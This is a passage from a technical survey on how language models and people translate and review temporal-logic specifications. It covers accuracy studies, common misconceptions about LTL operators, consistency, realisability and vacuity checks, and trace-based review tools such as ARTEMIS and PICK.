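Newcomb and Ochoa's August 2026 study reports more encouraging results. They took 15 requirements from seven real specification documents and asked six models to translate each one five times, with two worked examples in the prompt. The models chose their own propositions, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The translations were correct 83% of the time for GPT 5.2, 81% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 75% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 63% for the weakest model, GPT 5-mini. Each model produced 75 formulas, so the top two differ by one correct translation.

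The models did badly on two requirements that look simple. One allows manual override except during two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO. A typical wrong answer, from GPT 5-mini, was:

G((automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override permitted)

This formula requires override to be available in normal conditions but doesn't forbid it during EMCON or HERO, which the exception was meant to do. The missing part is G((EMCON ∨ HERO) → ¬override permitted). Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct. The other difficult requirement allows the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. The models often included the rule for the talker or the rule for the listeners but not both, and 27% of translations were correct.

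By contrast, every model was right every time on a longer requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens. The requirement states its trigger, response and stopping conditions in an order that maps directly onto LTL. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that such explicit structure matters more than length or apparent difficulty.

Asking a model to translate the same requirement again isn't a reliable way to check its formula. GPT 5.2 had the highest accuracy but was the least likely to produce the same formula twice, partly because it found different ways to write equivalent formulas. The models also kept making the same mistake on the requirement about manual override.

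By late 2025, the best general models correctly translated about four in five short requirements when a person judged the result, and about half of the tricky sentences that had a single accepted answer. Newer models probably do better, but 15 requirements are too few to determine how much reviewing an engineer could safely skip.

### Adding training, grammar and checks

Several groups have built systems around smaller models instead of relying on a prompt alone.

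*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trains a model with 3 billion parameters on about 180,000 pairs of requirements and formulas. The model first rewrites the requirement in a stilted English that mirrors LTL, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q", and a program converts this to a formula. Without this intermediate language, accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7%. In ARTEMIS, a tool for translating and reviewing requirements, Mendoza and colleagues also report higher accuracy when a model writes FRETish instead of LTL.

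An intermediate language must show which words each operator applies to. Quansah and Bonnah's printed conversion rules turn both (p U q) ∧ r and p U (q ∧ r) into "p until q and r". Their software presumably adds brackets, since they report that every formula survived conversion into the language and back.

They also used a verifier during training. The model earned a reward for a formula that was well formed and could be either true or false, and a smaller reward if the formula needed repair. The reward did not depend on what the requirement meant, so "eventually, p" would earn the full reward for any requirement. The reward still improved accuracy, which was 18.2% without it.

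The same checks can also filter outputs after training, when there is no reference formula to compare with. They rejected contradictions, formulas that are always true and formulas with broken syntax, but 71.6% of the wrong formulas passed. Since 86% of all outputs passed and only 27.8% were right, about a third of the formulas that passed were right.

*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses models small enough to run on a company's own computers, so that confidential requirements need not be sent outside the company. The system finds similar sentences in a library of solved examples and adds them to the prompt. It blocks any word that would break the grammar of LTL, and it can check a set of formulas for contradictions. On 70 test sentences, the best model improved from 68.5% to 78.6%, and one weak model from 7% to 40%.

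Putting the grammar in the prompt halved the best model's accuracy to 34.2%. In the study by Danso and colleagues, the best score with the detailed prompt was also no higher than with the minimal one. Models seem to learn more from similar examples than from a definition of the language.

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) enforces the grammar in training as well. One small model marks which words belong to which proposition, without rewriting the sentence. When the researchers gave this job to GPT-4o, it sometimes reworded the sentence and dropped words such as "eventually". Another model then writes the formula, choosing at each step from at most 20 permitted symbols instead of about 32,000. After training on 2,000 examples, the system scored over 99% on each of three collections of mostly robot commands. When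 the researchers left a collection out of training, the system's score on that collection fell to between 21% and 63%.

| Study | Method | Test | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danso and colleagues | Prompts for seven general models | 447 short sentences | Equivalent to one reference | 24% on average, 72% at best |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Two examples in the prompt, six general models | 15 requirements from real documents | Accepted by a human reviewer | 63% to 83% |
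| Quansah and Bonnah | Trained model, intermediate language, verifier | Requirements from 13 fields | Equivalent to one reference | 27.8% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Small models, retrieved examples, enforced grammar | 36 hard sentences | Equivalent to one reference | 50% to 75% |
| English and colleagues | Trained models, enforced grammar | Three collections of commands | Match with a reference | 99% on familiar collections, 21% to 63% on new ones |

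### Why the scores are hard to compare

The ranking in the table is weak evidence of which method is best, because the tests differ so much. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, scored above 61% with the Python prompt on the sentences used by Danso and colleagues, but 12.9% with five examples in the prompt on Quansah and Bonnah's requirements. Some of Quansah and Bonnah's formulas have operators nested more than a dozen levels deep.

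Propositions account for part of the difference. If the test supplies them, a model can't choose bad ones, but it can still fail by using a name that isn't on the list. Quansah and Bonnah report that general models failed their test mainly in this way. If the model chooses its own propositions, someone has to match them to the reference by hand, as Danso and colleagues did for some of their tests, or judge the whole formula by eye. A human judge can recognise a good answer that looks very different from the reference, but can also miss a misplaced bracket.

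Many sentences also have more than one defensible reading. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later step. On their 36 hard sentences, accuracy was 50% when the formula had to match the reference and 64% when other plausible readings also counted as correct. A test with one reference per sentence therefore partly measures whether the model's formula uses the same reading as the reference. But if every plausible reading counts, a formula can pass without being the one an engineer needs, since an engineer usually needs one particular reading.

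Finally, a model's training data may have included the answers. Danso and colleagues couldn't rule this out because some of their sentences are public, so they treat their scores as an upper limit. One collection of robot commands has a related problem. It contains 2,130 different sentences but only 39 different formulas, so a model trained on it can do well by learning which of the 39 fits each sentence.

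Andresel and colleagues measured the effect. Their library of solved examples contained sentences with the same structure as 15 of the 36 hard test sentences, and removing these examples lowered the score from 75% to 50%. One test sentence was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", which could refer to times when a and b are both false or to times when at least one of them is. The model gave the expected "at least one" reading when the library contained a near-copy of the sentence, but gave the "both" reading without it. When the researchers changed the formula stored with the near-copy, the model's answer changed to match. A company could therefore store the reading it wants for each ambiguous phrase that recurs in its requirements.

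## How well people read and write temporal formulas

Formulas need checking whether a person or a language model writes them, and reviewers can catch a wrong one only if they read it correctly. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study this after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed the mistake.

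### Four rounds of questions

The study ran in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in a logic course at a US university wrote questions for each other and answered them, which showed where people went wrong. The researchers gave the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's class, 29 researchers who had already used LTL, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. All the questions were about simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

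| Group | Wrong when describing a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |

Some of the writing errors are debatable. "Blue will turn on" can mean that blue is on now or later, or that it has to switch from off to on. The 57 students wrote 18 formulas that were marked wrong but fit a reasonable reading of the question. Accepting these would lower the students' error rate to about 41%. The researchers' error rate comes from only 58 formulas, two per person, about 16 of them wrong.

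The reading scores are probably too high, because someone who describes red U green as "red is on until green is on" gets full marks without showing that they know what "until" means in LTL. So Greenman and colleagues also showed people a formula and a trace, and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula.

### The common misconceptions

Anyone can slip, but some people had a wrong idea of what an operator means. Each formula below has a trace on which the wrong idea gives the wrong verdict:

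| Misconception | Formula | Trace | Mistaken verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" goes without saying | red → X ¬red | Red is off at step 0 and on from then on | False | True |
| "Until" doesn't require its second part | red U blue | Red is always on, blue never | True | False |
| "Until" forces its first part to stop | red U blue | Red is always on, and blue comes on at step 2 | False | True |
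| "Eventually" refers to the first occurrence | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red is on at steps 0 and 2 only | False | True |

A missing "always" (G) was the most common writing error in all three groups. A formula without G in front applies only to the first step. If an engineer writes the complaint rule as complaint → F reply, an agent can satisfy it by answering a complaint at step 0 and ignoring every later one.

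About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that red U blue could be true even if blue never came on. The faulty refund rule, ¬refund U approved, looks correct to a reviewer with this misconception. People with this misconception can still write correct formulas, so it can go unnoticed. For example, they may write (red U blue) ∧ F blue, adding the unnecessary F blue because they don't realize that "until" already guarantees blue.

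The English word "until" encourages people to think that the condition before it must stop holding once the condition after it is met. *Eventually, Understanding*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, gives the example "the robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", which implies that the motor then turns off. In LTL, `on U arrived` lets the motor keep running after the robot arrives. To require the motor to turn off, the formula should be `on U (¬on ∧ arrived)`. In the 2022 study, this misconception appeared only when people read formulas, not when they wrote them.

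The last formula in the table was a common wrong answer to "the red light is on in exactly one state". It requires red to be on in some state and off in every later state, but it allows red to be on in any number of earlier states. If the rule is that an agent issues exactly one refund, F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund) also accepts a run with ten refunds. The correct version is ¬refund U (refund ∧ X G ¬refund). Both students and researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

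Another popular wrong answer was (G red) U ¬red, presumably meant as "red stays on until it goes off". Greenman and colleagues, who specialize in these misconceptions, mistakenly call this formula unsatisfiable. It is true whenever red is off at step 0, because "until" then requires nothing of its first part.

### Errors that arise because traces end

In 2024, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested people on the differences between LTL and LTLf. They surveyed two classes at a UK university and researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

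| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2023 | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The symposium group did worst, but this doesn't show that the researchers knew less than the students, who answered as homework shortly after a lecture on LTLf. The researchers had 15 minutes during a conference, although many finished later, and only 11 of them said they knew LTLf in particular.

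Most of the errors specific to LTLf involved the length of the trace. Consider this formula:

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

On an infinite trace, the formula means that once red comes on, it is on at every second step forever. On a finite trace, every red step still requires another two steps later, so a trace containing red could never end, and the formula is true only if red never comes on. Seven people missed this, including one who wrote that the trace must have at least three states. The first repair of the refund rule, Wait ∧ G(refund → X Wait), also failed because it required a step after the last one.

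Using the weak "next", which is true at the last step regardless of the formula it applies to, can cause the opposite error. The question asked for a formula for traces in which blue is on in the first state, off in the second, and keeps alternating. Nine answers used the weak "next" throughout, so they accepted a trace that stops after one step. Greenman and colleagues suggest that a tool could expose both errors by listing the trace lengths a formula accepts.

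Formulas can also change meaning when people move them between LTLf and LTL. In LTLf, F G green means that green is on in the final state. In LTL, where there is no final state, it means that green eventually stays on forever. Six students gave the same formula for LTL, but the right answer was that LTL can't express the requirement.

### Judging whether a specification is good enough

A reviewer usually has to decide whether every behaviour that a specification allows is acceptable, which is harder than judging one trace. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this, using a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue team wins by bringing the flag home without getting too close to red players, who don't move. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification for blue's plans, and had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win.

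Here is a simplified example of how a specification can fail. Suppose that blue starts at home and the specification is:

F[0,20] at flag ∧ F[0,30] at home

The specification is invalid because a plan can satisfy it without winning. Blue is already at home at step 0, so a plan that walks to the flag and stays there satisfies it. Someone who only looks for a winning plan could miss this, because fetching the flag and returning home also satisfies the specification.

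The 62 participants came mostly from the general public, and 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each judged 30 cases as valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the specification, or invalid because blue could lose. The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 33%. Always answering "valid" would score about 50%, slightly better than the average participant, because half of the specifications were valid.

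More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found a winning plan. For a reviewer, approving a bad specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because it lets the fault through.

Siu and colleagues also found signs of this bias in the trace questions from the 2022 LTL study, where people had more trouble with traces that violated the formula. The misconception that "until" doesn't require its second part may explain some of this difficulty, because it leads people to accept traces they should reject.

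Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to make confidence a useful guide to accuracy. Those who knew formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. They tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference either, though the longest had only 49 symbols.

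These results count against the common claim in robotics that people can understand a robot's behaviour if it comes with a temporal formula. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None had tested whether anyone besides the authors could interpret the formulas.

### Whether professionals would do better

None of these studies set out to recruit engineers who review specifications for a living. Such engineers would likely do better. They know the system, while Siu's participants had just learned the rules of a new game. They also have more time and can ask colleagues what a requirement means.

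Engineers at work can also check what a formula means by running it on examples, which is how the NASA team discovered that "If" in FRETish didn't mean what they had assumed. The 57 students in the 2022 study could check whether a formula was well formed, but were not supposed to check what it meant. A verifier helps less than running examples because, as Greenman and colleagues point out, it finds no counterexample if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

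Preparation also makes a large difference. When the 2023 UK students answered the LTL questions from the earlier study as homework after a lecture, 92% of their answers were correct.

Most formulas in these studies have only a few operators, but real specifications, such as the longest FRET formulas, can be much longer. Professional reviewers may also expect a specification to be correct, which could strengthen the tendency to approve.

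So neither the 28% nor the 45% is a sensible estimate of how often a professional team gets a formula wrong. The list of misconceptions is more likely to apply to professionals, because the same ones appeared among students at two universities and among researchers. A reviewer can use the list as a checklist and, for example, check what happens in every "until" formula if the second part never becomes true.

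### Training and better notation

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, turned the list into LTL Tutor, a free website with multiple-choice questions. The tutor generates a formula, describes it in English and creates wrong options that each match a known misconception. Suppose the description is that each time the engine is on, the headlight is on at that moment or later. The correct answer and three wrong options are:

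- G(engine → F headlight), which is correct
- engine → F headlight, which lacks "always"
- G(engine → headlight), which lacks "eventually"
- F(engine → headlight), which has "eventually" in place of "always"

When a user picks a wrong option, the tutor shows a trace on which that option differs from the correct formula. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor also explains the misconception that best fits the user's mistakes and chooses later formulas so that the user practises the same point.

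By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing "always" was again the most common problem and accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. These figures describe usage and errors, so they don't show whether the tutor improves understanding. People also chose their answers from a list, which is easier than writing a formula from scratch.

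One of the tutor's published rules is meant to detect the misconception that φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") can be true even if ψ never holds. The rule changes φ U ψ into (φ U ψ) ∧ F ψ, but the two formulas are equivalent, so it can't produce a wrong option. That may be why this misconception isn't among the tutor's three most common, even though about half of the 57 students had it.

Other evidence on training is mixed. Greenman and colleagues tested beginners in a US embedded systems course who had only a textbook to learn from, then tested the class again after a lecture. Errors in describing formulas fell from 48% to 39%, but errors in writing them fell only from 66% to 63%. The second test was harder, so these figures may understate how much the students learned.

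Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried a different kind of practice on the capture-the-flag problem. They asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. The others first had to draw example plans that satisfied the specification, either three winning plans before answering "valid" or one losing plan before answering "invalid". Some of them also got feedback on whether their plans satisfied the specification.

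Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. With only two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, so this isn't clearly better than the 45% in the earlier study. The exercise may also have encouraged the wrong kind of search. Finding three winning plans doesn't show that a specification is valid, and looking for them repeats the habit that probably caused the bias towards approval. Requiring people to search seriously for a losing plan before answering "valid" would make more sense.

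Changing the notation is sometimes easier than training people. The 57 students used a language called Electrum, which wrote the "next" operator as "after". Some of them wrote "Red after (not Red)" as if "after" joined two events, as it does in English. Electrum implicitly inserted an "and", so the formula meant "red is on now and off at the next step". The next year's course used the name "next_state" instead, and the board of Alloy, the modelling language that Electrum extends, agreed that the language should stop inserting "and" between terms on the same line. The mistaken formula would then produce an error instead of a wrong specification.

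Reviewers may be able to check a formula without reading it. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues) reports experiments in which novices who accepted or rejected example traces chose the right LTL formula about as often as people with training.

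## Reviewing a specification before it is used

Programs can find several kinds of fault in a specification before anyone trains or verifies a system against it. But they can't check whether the specification matches what the author meant, so a person still has to do that. One way to do it without reading formulas is to judge example traces.

### Consistency

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. Andresel and colleagues give a small set that fails:

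- Every request must be granted: G(request → F grant)
- Requests will not be granted: G ¬grant
- Some request will be made: F request

Requirements can conflict as a set even when any two of them can hold together. For example, "every request is granted", "nothing is granted" and "a request is made" cannot all be true, but the first two are compatible if nobody makes a request. The standard that Melani and colleagues follow defines a consistent set as one without "individual requirements which are contradictory". An engineer could easily take that to mean checking requirements in pairs, which would miss this conflict.

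A solver checks consistency by searching for a trace that satisfies every formula at once. According to *STLSat* (2026), such tools may return an example signal if the requirements are consistent, and the conflicting requirements if they aren't. A solver can also check whether a requirement is redundant by searching for a trace that violates it but satisfies all the others. If no such trace exists, the requirement is redundant.

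Redundant formulas can be a sign that a translation has lost part of the requirements. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed into FRETISH. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while it gives audio feedback. Another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which covered stopping the feedback but not listening for speech.

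A consistency check can also expose translation errors, but only if the reviewer knows what the result should be. In one test by Andresel and colleagues, a language model translated each of the three rules about requests correctly, then joined them with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula was satisfiable even though the English rules contradict each other.

A set of rules passes a consistency check if a single trace satisfies all of them, even a trace in which nothing happens. The two rules behind the Waymo school-bus recall were "stay stopped while the bus's arm is out" and "if you are impeding a priority vehicle, move within d". They are consistent because a trace without a bus satisfies both.

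### Realisability

A stricter check, realisability checking, determines whether some implementation would meet the requirements whatever its environment does (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021, *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*). Each proposition is either an input, which the environment controls, or an output, which the system controls. At each step the environment picks the inputs and the system responds with outputs. The requirements are realisable if the system has a strategy that satisfies them against every sequence of inputs.

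The school-bus rules fail this check because the environment can keep "arm out" and "impeding" both true for longer than d. The checker finds this case without anyone suggesting it.

A strategy can't depend on future inputs. For example, a system can't follow the rule "warn exactly one step before each fault", or G(warning ↔ X fault), where ↔ means "if and only if". Every sequence of faults has a matching sequence of warnings, but to produce it the system would have to know each input one step before it arrives.

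Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's realisability checker on the dressing robot's requirements and found a conflict. One rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. Another required it to use several modes of communication before confirming if background noise was overpowering. When noise and ambiguity arise together, the robot can't obey both. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a new version of the confirmation rule and repeated the check, but they don't report the result.

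Many of the other failures occurred at the first step, because the requirements didn't specify how the system starts. Any rule that one event must come before another fails this way if the environment can make the later event happen at step 0. For some groups of requirements, the checker ran out of time and gave no answer.

The checker also ignores probabilities, so it can report conflicts that don't exist. For example, "go left with probability at least 0.4" and "go right with probability at least 0.4" are compatible, but the checker treats them as "go left" and "go right", which conflict.

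A realisable specification may still allow a useless system. For example, the rule against unapproved refunds is realisable because an agent can refuse every refund. A realisability check also can't establish whether the numbers in a specification are right. On a domain expert's advice, Chakraborty and colleagues changed "in a timely manner" to "within 30 seconds" in one requirement. A robot that can meet a 30-second deadline can also meet a 300-second one, so the check would not have detected a deadline ten times too long.

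### Vacuity

A formula holds vacuously if part of it makes no difference to the result, usually because its trigger never occurs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2001 and finding an efficient way to detect it. Kupferman and Vardi extended the definition in 2003 to any part of a formula that doesn't affect the result.

For a rule with a trigger, the test is to replace the response with "false" and check again. The complaint rule G(complaint → F reply) becomes G(complaint → F false), which simplifies to G ¬complaint. If a hundred test conversations all satisfy G ¬complaint, none of them contained a complaint, so they provide no evidence about replies. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies this change to STL rules about requests and responses, under the name "antecedent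 failure". The same test would have flagged the braking rule in the Uber example.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* deals with rules that are vacuous even before any system exists. Suppose a team adds "no refunds during the pilot", G ¬refund, to a specification that already includes "a confirmation must follow each refund". The specification is still consistent and realisable, but the confirmation rule no longer has any effect. The team can detect this by repeating the consistency check for each rule, with the added requirement that that rule's trigger occur. The check fails for the confirmation rule because no trace satisfies both G ¬refund and F refund.

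Some vacuous results are harmless. For example, a rule about engine fires should hold vacuously on almost every flight. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless. A rule can also pass the vacuity check and still be wrong. The formula complaint → F reply is faulty because it covers only the first step, yet it passes if a single test conversation opens with a complaint.

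Commercial model checkers include vacuity detection as a standard step. *Bounded Loops* reports no equivalent for the commands and test suites that usually check the work of language-model agents.

### Mutation

Replacing a response with "false" is a mutation, a small deliberate change to a formula. Other mutations can show whether a set of example traces is good enough. If the original and altered formulas give the same verdict on every trace, the traces provide no reason to prefer the original.

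Suppose a team checks the repaired refund rule on two conversations, "approve, refund" and "refund". The rule accepts the conversation with approval and rejects the one without, as it should. But so do two other versions of the rule:

| Formula | approve, refund | refund | lookup | approve, refund, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
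| ¬refund U approved | Accepts | Rejects | **Rejects** | Accepts |
| New approval needed for each refund | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | **Rejects** |

Adding the conversation "lookup", which has no approval or refund, exposes the faulty "until". Adding "approve, refund, refund" raises the question of whether one approval can cover several refunds, which the team may not have considered.

Random changes to a formula are often implausible, so Prasad and colleagues recommend using known misconceptions where possible. Some changes, such as adding F ψ to φ U ψ, produce an equivalent formula, and an equivalence check should remove them.

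Mutation only alters what is already in the formula, so no small change to the refund rule turns it into a rule about the refund amount.

### Choosing between formulas by judging traces

The conversations "lookup" and "approve, refund, refund" are distinguishing traces, because one candidate formula allows them and another forbids them. A reviewer who decides whether such a trace should be allowed chooses between the formulas without having to read them.

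Take the requirement "a confirmation must follow each refund", with r for refund and c for confirmation. A language model might suggest three translations:

- G(r → F c): after every refund, a confirmation eventually comes.
- G(r → X c): after every refund, a confirmation comes at the very next step.
- F r → F c: if there is ever a refund, there is a confirmation at some point.

Two short traces, read as complete conversations, are enough to choose between them:

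| Trace | G(r → F c) | G(r → X c) | F r → F c | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund, confirm, refund | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Rejects |
| refund, lookup, confirm | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Accepts |

The reviewer rejects the trace "refund, confirm, refund" because the last refund never gets a confirmation. This rules out F r → F c, which allows the trace. The reviewer accepts "refund, lookup, confirm", in which the agent looks something up before it confirms. This rules out G(r → X c), which requires a confirmation immediately after each refund, and leaves G(r → F c).

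Random examples are a poor substitute for traces chosen in this way. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) used a program to search for known target formulas in simulated worlds, including a taxi service and a room with a locked door. In 135 cases, the program stopped too early, with the wrong formula. Up to 300 random runs of the simulated world per case exposed the error in only 21 cases.

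### ARTEMIS: fewer and simpler questions

A language model may suggest hundreds of candidate formulas. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, takes the two likeliest candidates and shows the user a trace that satisfies only one of them, which the user accepts or rejects. Each answer removes at least one candidate, so n candidates can take up to n − 1 questions. ARTEMIS, the tool from Mendoza and colleagues, looks for a trace that satisfies about half of the remaining candidates. Either answer removes about half of them, so the number of questions grows with the logarithm of n. For 1,000 candidates, ARTEMIS needs about 10 questions instead of up to 999. However, if no trace satisfies more than one candidate, each rejection removes only one.

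ARTEMIS also makes the traces easier to judge by showing traces for one part of the sentence at a time. In the autopilot requirement, the trigger "exceeding sensor limits" has two candidate readings and the response "latch an autopilot pullup" has nine, which makes 18 combinations. But the traces for the response show only whether the pull-up is on at each step, and three answers are enough to choose one of the nine readings. The user first has to check that splitting the sentence hasn't removed or added any meaning.

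To generate these traces, ARTEMIS needs a formula for each part alone, which it finds by fixing the other variables so that only that part matters. For example, if nothing has failed and the aircraft exceeds the limit only at step 0, the full formula G((¬fail ∧ limit) → X pullup) is true exactly when X pullup is true. ARTEMIS can therefore use X pullup to represent this reading of the response.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements in five datasets, from fields such as medical ventilators, aviation and nuclear robotics. Each method produced ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one matched a reading that an expert found plausible. By this measure, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best alternative when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as accurate when both used GPT-4.1.

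For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.52 times fewer traces than LTLTalk on average. In the worst case, it needed 11 traces, while LTLTalk needed 93. Generating the traces took 19 seconds on average, but about 40 minutes in the slowest case.

In this comparison, a program rather than a person accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so it made no mistakes. Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates so that each set contained a right answer. The experiment therefore measured how many questions a perfect reviewer would need.

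Reviewers make mistakes, and with this method a single wrong answer removes the right formula. If a reviewer judges each trace correctly with probability 95%, independently of the others, the chance of judging 11 traces correctly is 57%. For 93 traces it is below 1%. Asking fewer questions therefore helps a lot, but even with 11 there is a 43% chance of losing the right formula.

### PICK: how people judge examples

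PICK, Prasad and colleagues' tool, allows for some mistakes in the user's answers. It shows two examples at a time and counts each answer as votes on all the candidates. If the user accepts an example, candidates that allow it get a vote in favour and the rest get a vote against. If the user rejects it, candidates that allow it get a vote against and the rest get no vote, so a candidate can't win just because the user rejected examples that other candidates allow.

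PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it. In early trials one vote was enough, and many participants ended up with no candidates left. Users can also answer "unsure" or go back and change an answer.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions (patterns that describe text, such as valid dates), access-control policies and LTL. For regular expressions and policies, they compared three groups of 50 crowdworkers. One group chose directly from a list of candidates, and the other two judged examples, with the list either visible or hidden. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

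| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four regular expressions | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| Three access-control policies | 44% | 65% | 67% |

The improvement was statistically significant for three of the regular expressions and two of the policies, in at least one of the groups that judged examples. Showing the list made no significant difference.

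The LTL study had only one group, of 50 crowdworkers who weren't expected to know LTL. They judged traces of coloured lights for three requirements and never saw a formula. The candidate formulas, which people had written in two earlier studies of LTL misconceptions, always included the right one. The crowdworkers arrived at the right formula 56% of the time. In the earlier studies, people who had learned LTL gave the right formula for the same requirements 43% and 44% of the time.

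This comparison favors PICK, because the earlier participants had to write their own formulas, while the crowdworkers only had to narrow down a set of at most nine. Still, choosing at random from those sets would have been right only about 20% of the time. PICK had a significant advantage over the earlier studies on only one requirement, "red is on in exactly one state". The study suggests that untrained people can help choose a formula, but a 44% failure rate is far too high for them to be the only reviewers of an important specification.

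Allowing for mistakes also means that people must judge more traces. Participants who found the right formula judged a median of 8 traces when there were three candidates and 14 when there were nine. If every judgment were correct and halved the remaining candidates, nine candidates would take about four judgments.

### When no candidate is right

Both tools depend on having the right formula among the candidates. For 14% of the requirements in the ARTEMIS study, the language model produced no plausible formula in up to 1,000 attempts. Without the experts' formulas, a reviewer of those requirements could only have rejected every candidate or accepted a wrong one.

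People who judge examples are more likely to notice that every candidate is wrong. In the PICK study, none of the four candidate regular expressions for valid dates was correct. Only 26% of participants who chose from the list recognised this, compared with 70% of those who judged examples with the list visible and 66% of those who did so with it hidden. But in the access-control study, participants who judged examples were also more likely to reject every policy when one was right. Rejecting every policy can therefore be a reviewer's mistake, though it is safer than accepting a wrong policy that looks right.

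To reject every candidate, the reviewer must also see a trace that shows the last one is wrong. Suppose each refund in the earlier example needs its own confirmation before the next refund, so the right formula is G(r → X(¬r U c)). This formula also forbids "refund, confirm, refund" and allows "refund, lookup, confirm", so the reviewer gives the same two answers and ends up with G(r → F c). That formula allows "refund, refund, confirm", which the reviewer would have rejected but never sees, because the process stops when only one candidate remains. PICK's designers suggest that it could keep showing traces after that point, which would give the reviewer another chance to spot the fault.

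Roy and Huang generate every LTLf formula up to a chosen size instead of depending on a language model's suggestions. Their program found all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. When any sequence of events was possible, it needed about 16 labelled traces on average, including ten random ones at the start. One target had the same form as G(r → X(¬r U c)), the formula for a robot that must deliver each object before picking up another. As in the ARTEMIS study, a program took the reviewer's place.

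The method works only for short formulas. With a limit of eight symbols, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. With a limit of nine, one run generated 31.4 million and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Many real requirements are longer than nine symbols.

If the size of the formula is not limited, even perfect answers about example traces may not be enough to identify it. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) shows that no finite set of finite traces can distinguish "a confirmation eventually comes" from all other LTL formulas. For example, if the longest trace has 20 steps, "a confirmation comes within 100 steps" gives the same verdict as the original formula on every trace. The paper proposes patterns as a partial remedy. If a reviewer accepts the pattern "any number of steps without a confirmation, then a confirmation",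 that one answer rules out every deadline.

Traces also don't help reviewers find a requirement that nobody has thought of. The traces for the refund example show only refunds, confirmations and other steps such as lookups, so the reviewer never sees a confirmation that gives the wrong amount. Engineers need another way to find such requirements. The dressing robot's requirements came from a hazard analysis, which partly used five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) to search for ways the robot's behaviour could go wrong.

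Applying "omission" to the confirmation message gives the original requirement, that the agent must confirm every refund. "Commission" gives a new requirement, that the agent must not confirm a refund it never made. All three original candidates allow such false confirmations. "Value" gives the requirement that the amount must be right, and writing this as a formula requires a new atomic proposition.

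## Verifying that a learned controller reaches its goal in time

A proof that a trained controller satisfies its specification has to cover every allowed starting state, and even a small region contains infinitely many. Reachability analysis therefore follows the whole set of possible states forward in time. The alternative is a certificate, a function whose value falls at every step until the system reaches its goal.

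### Following a set of states

Suppose a craft moves along a line towards a dock. Its position x, the distance still to go, starts at no more than 10, and the craft has docked once x is at most 1. At each step a neural network π reads x and outputs a movement, so the next position is x + π(x). Reachability analysis works like this:

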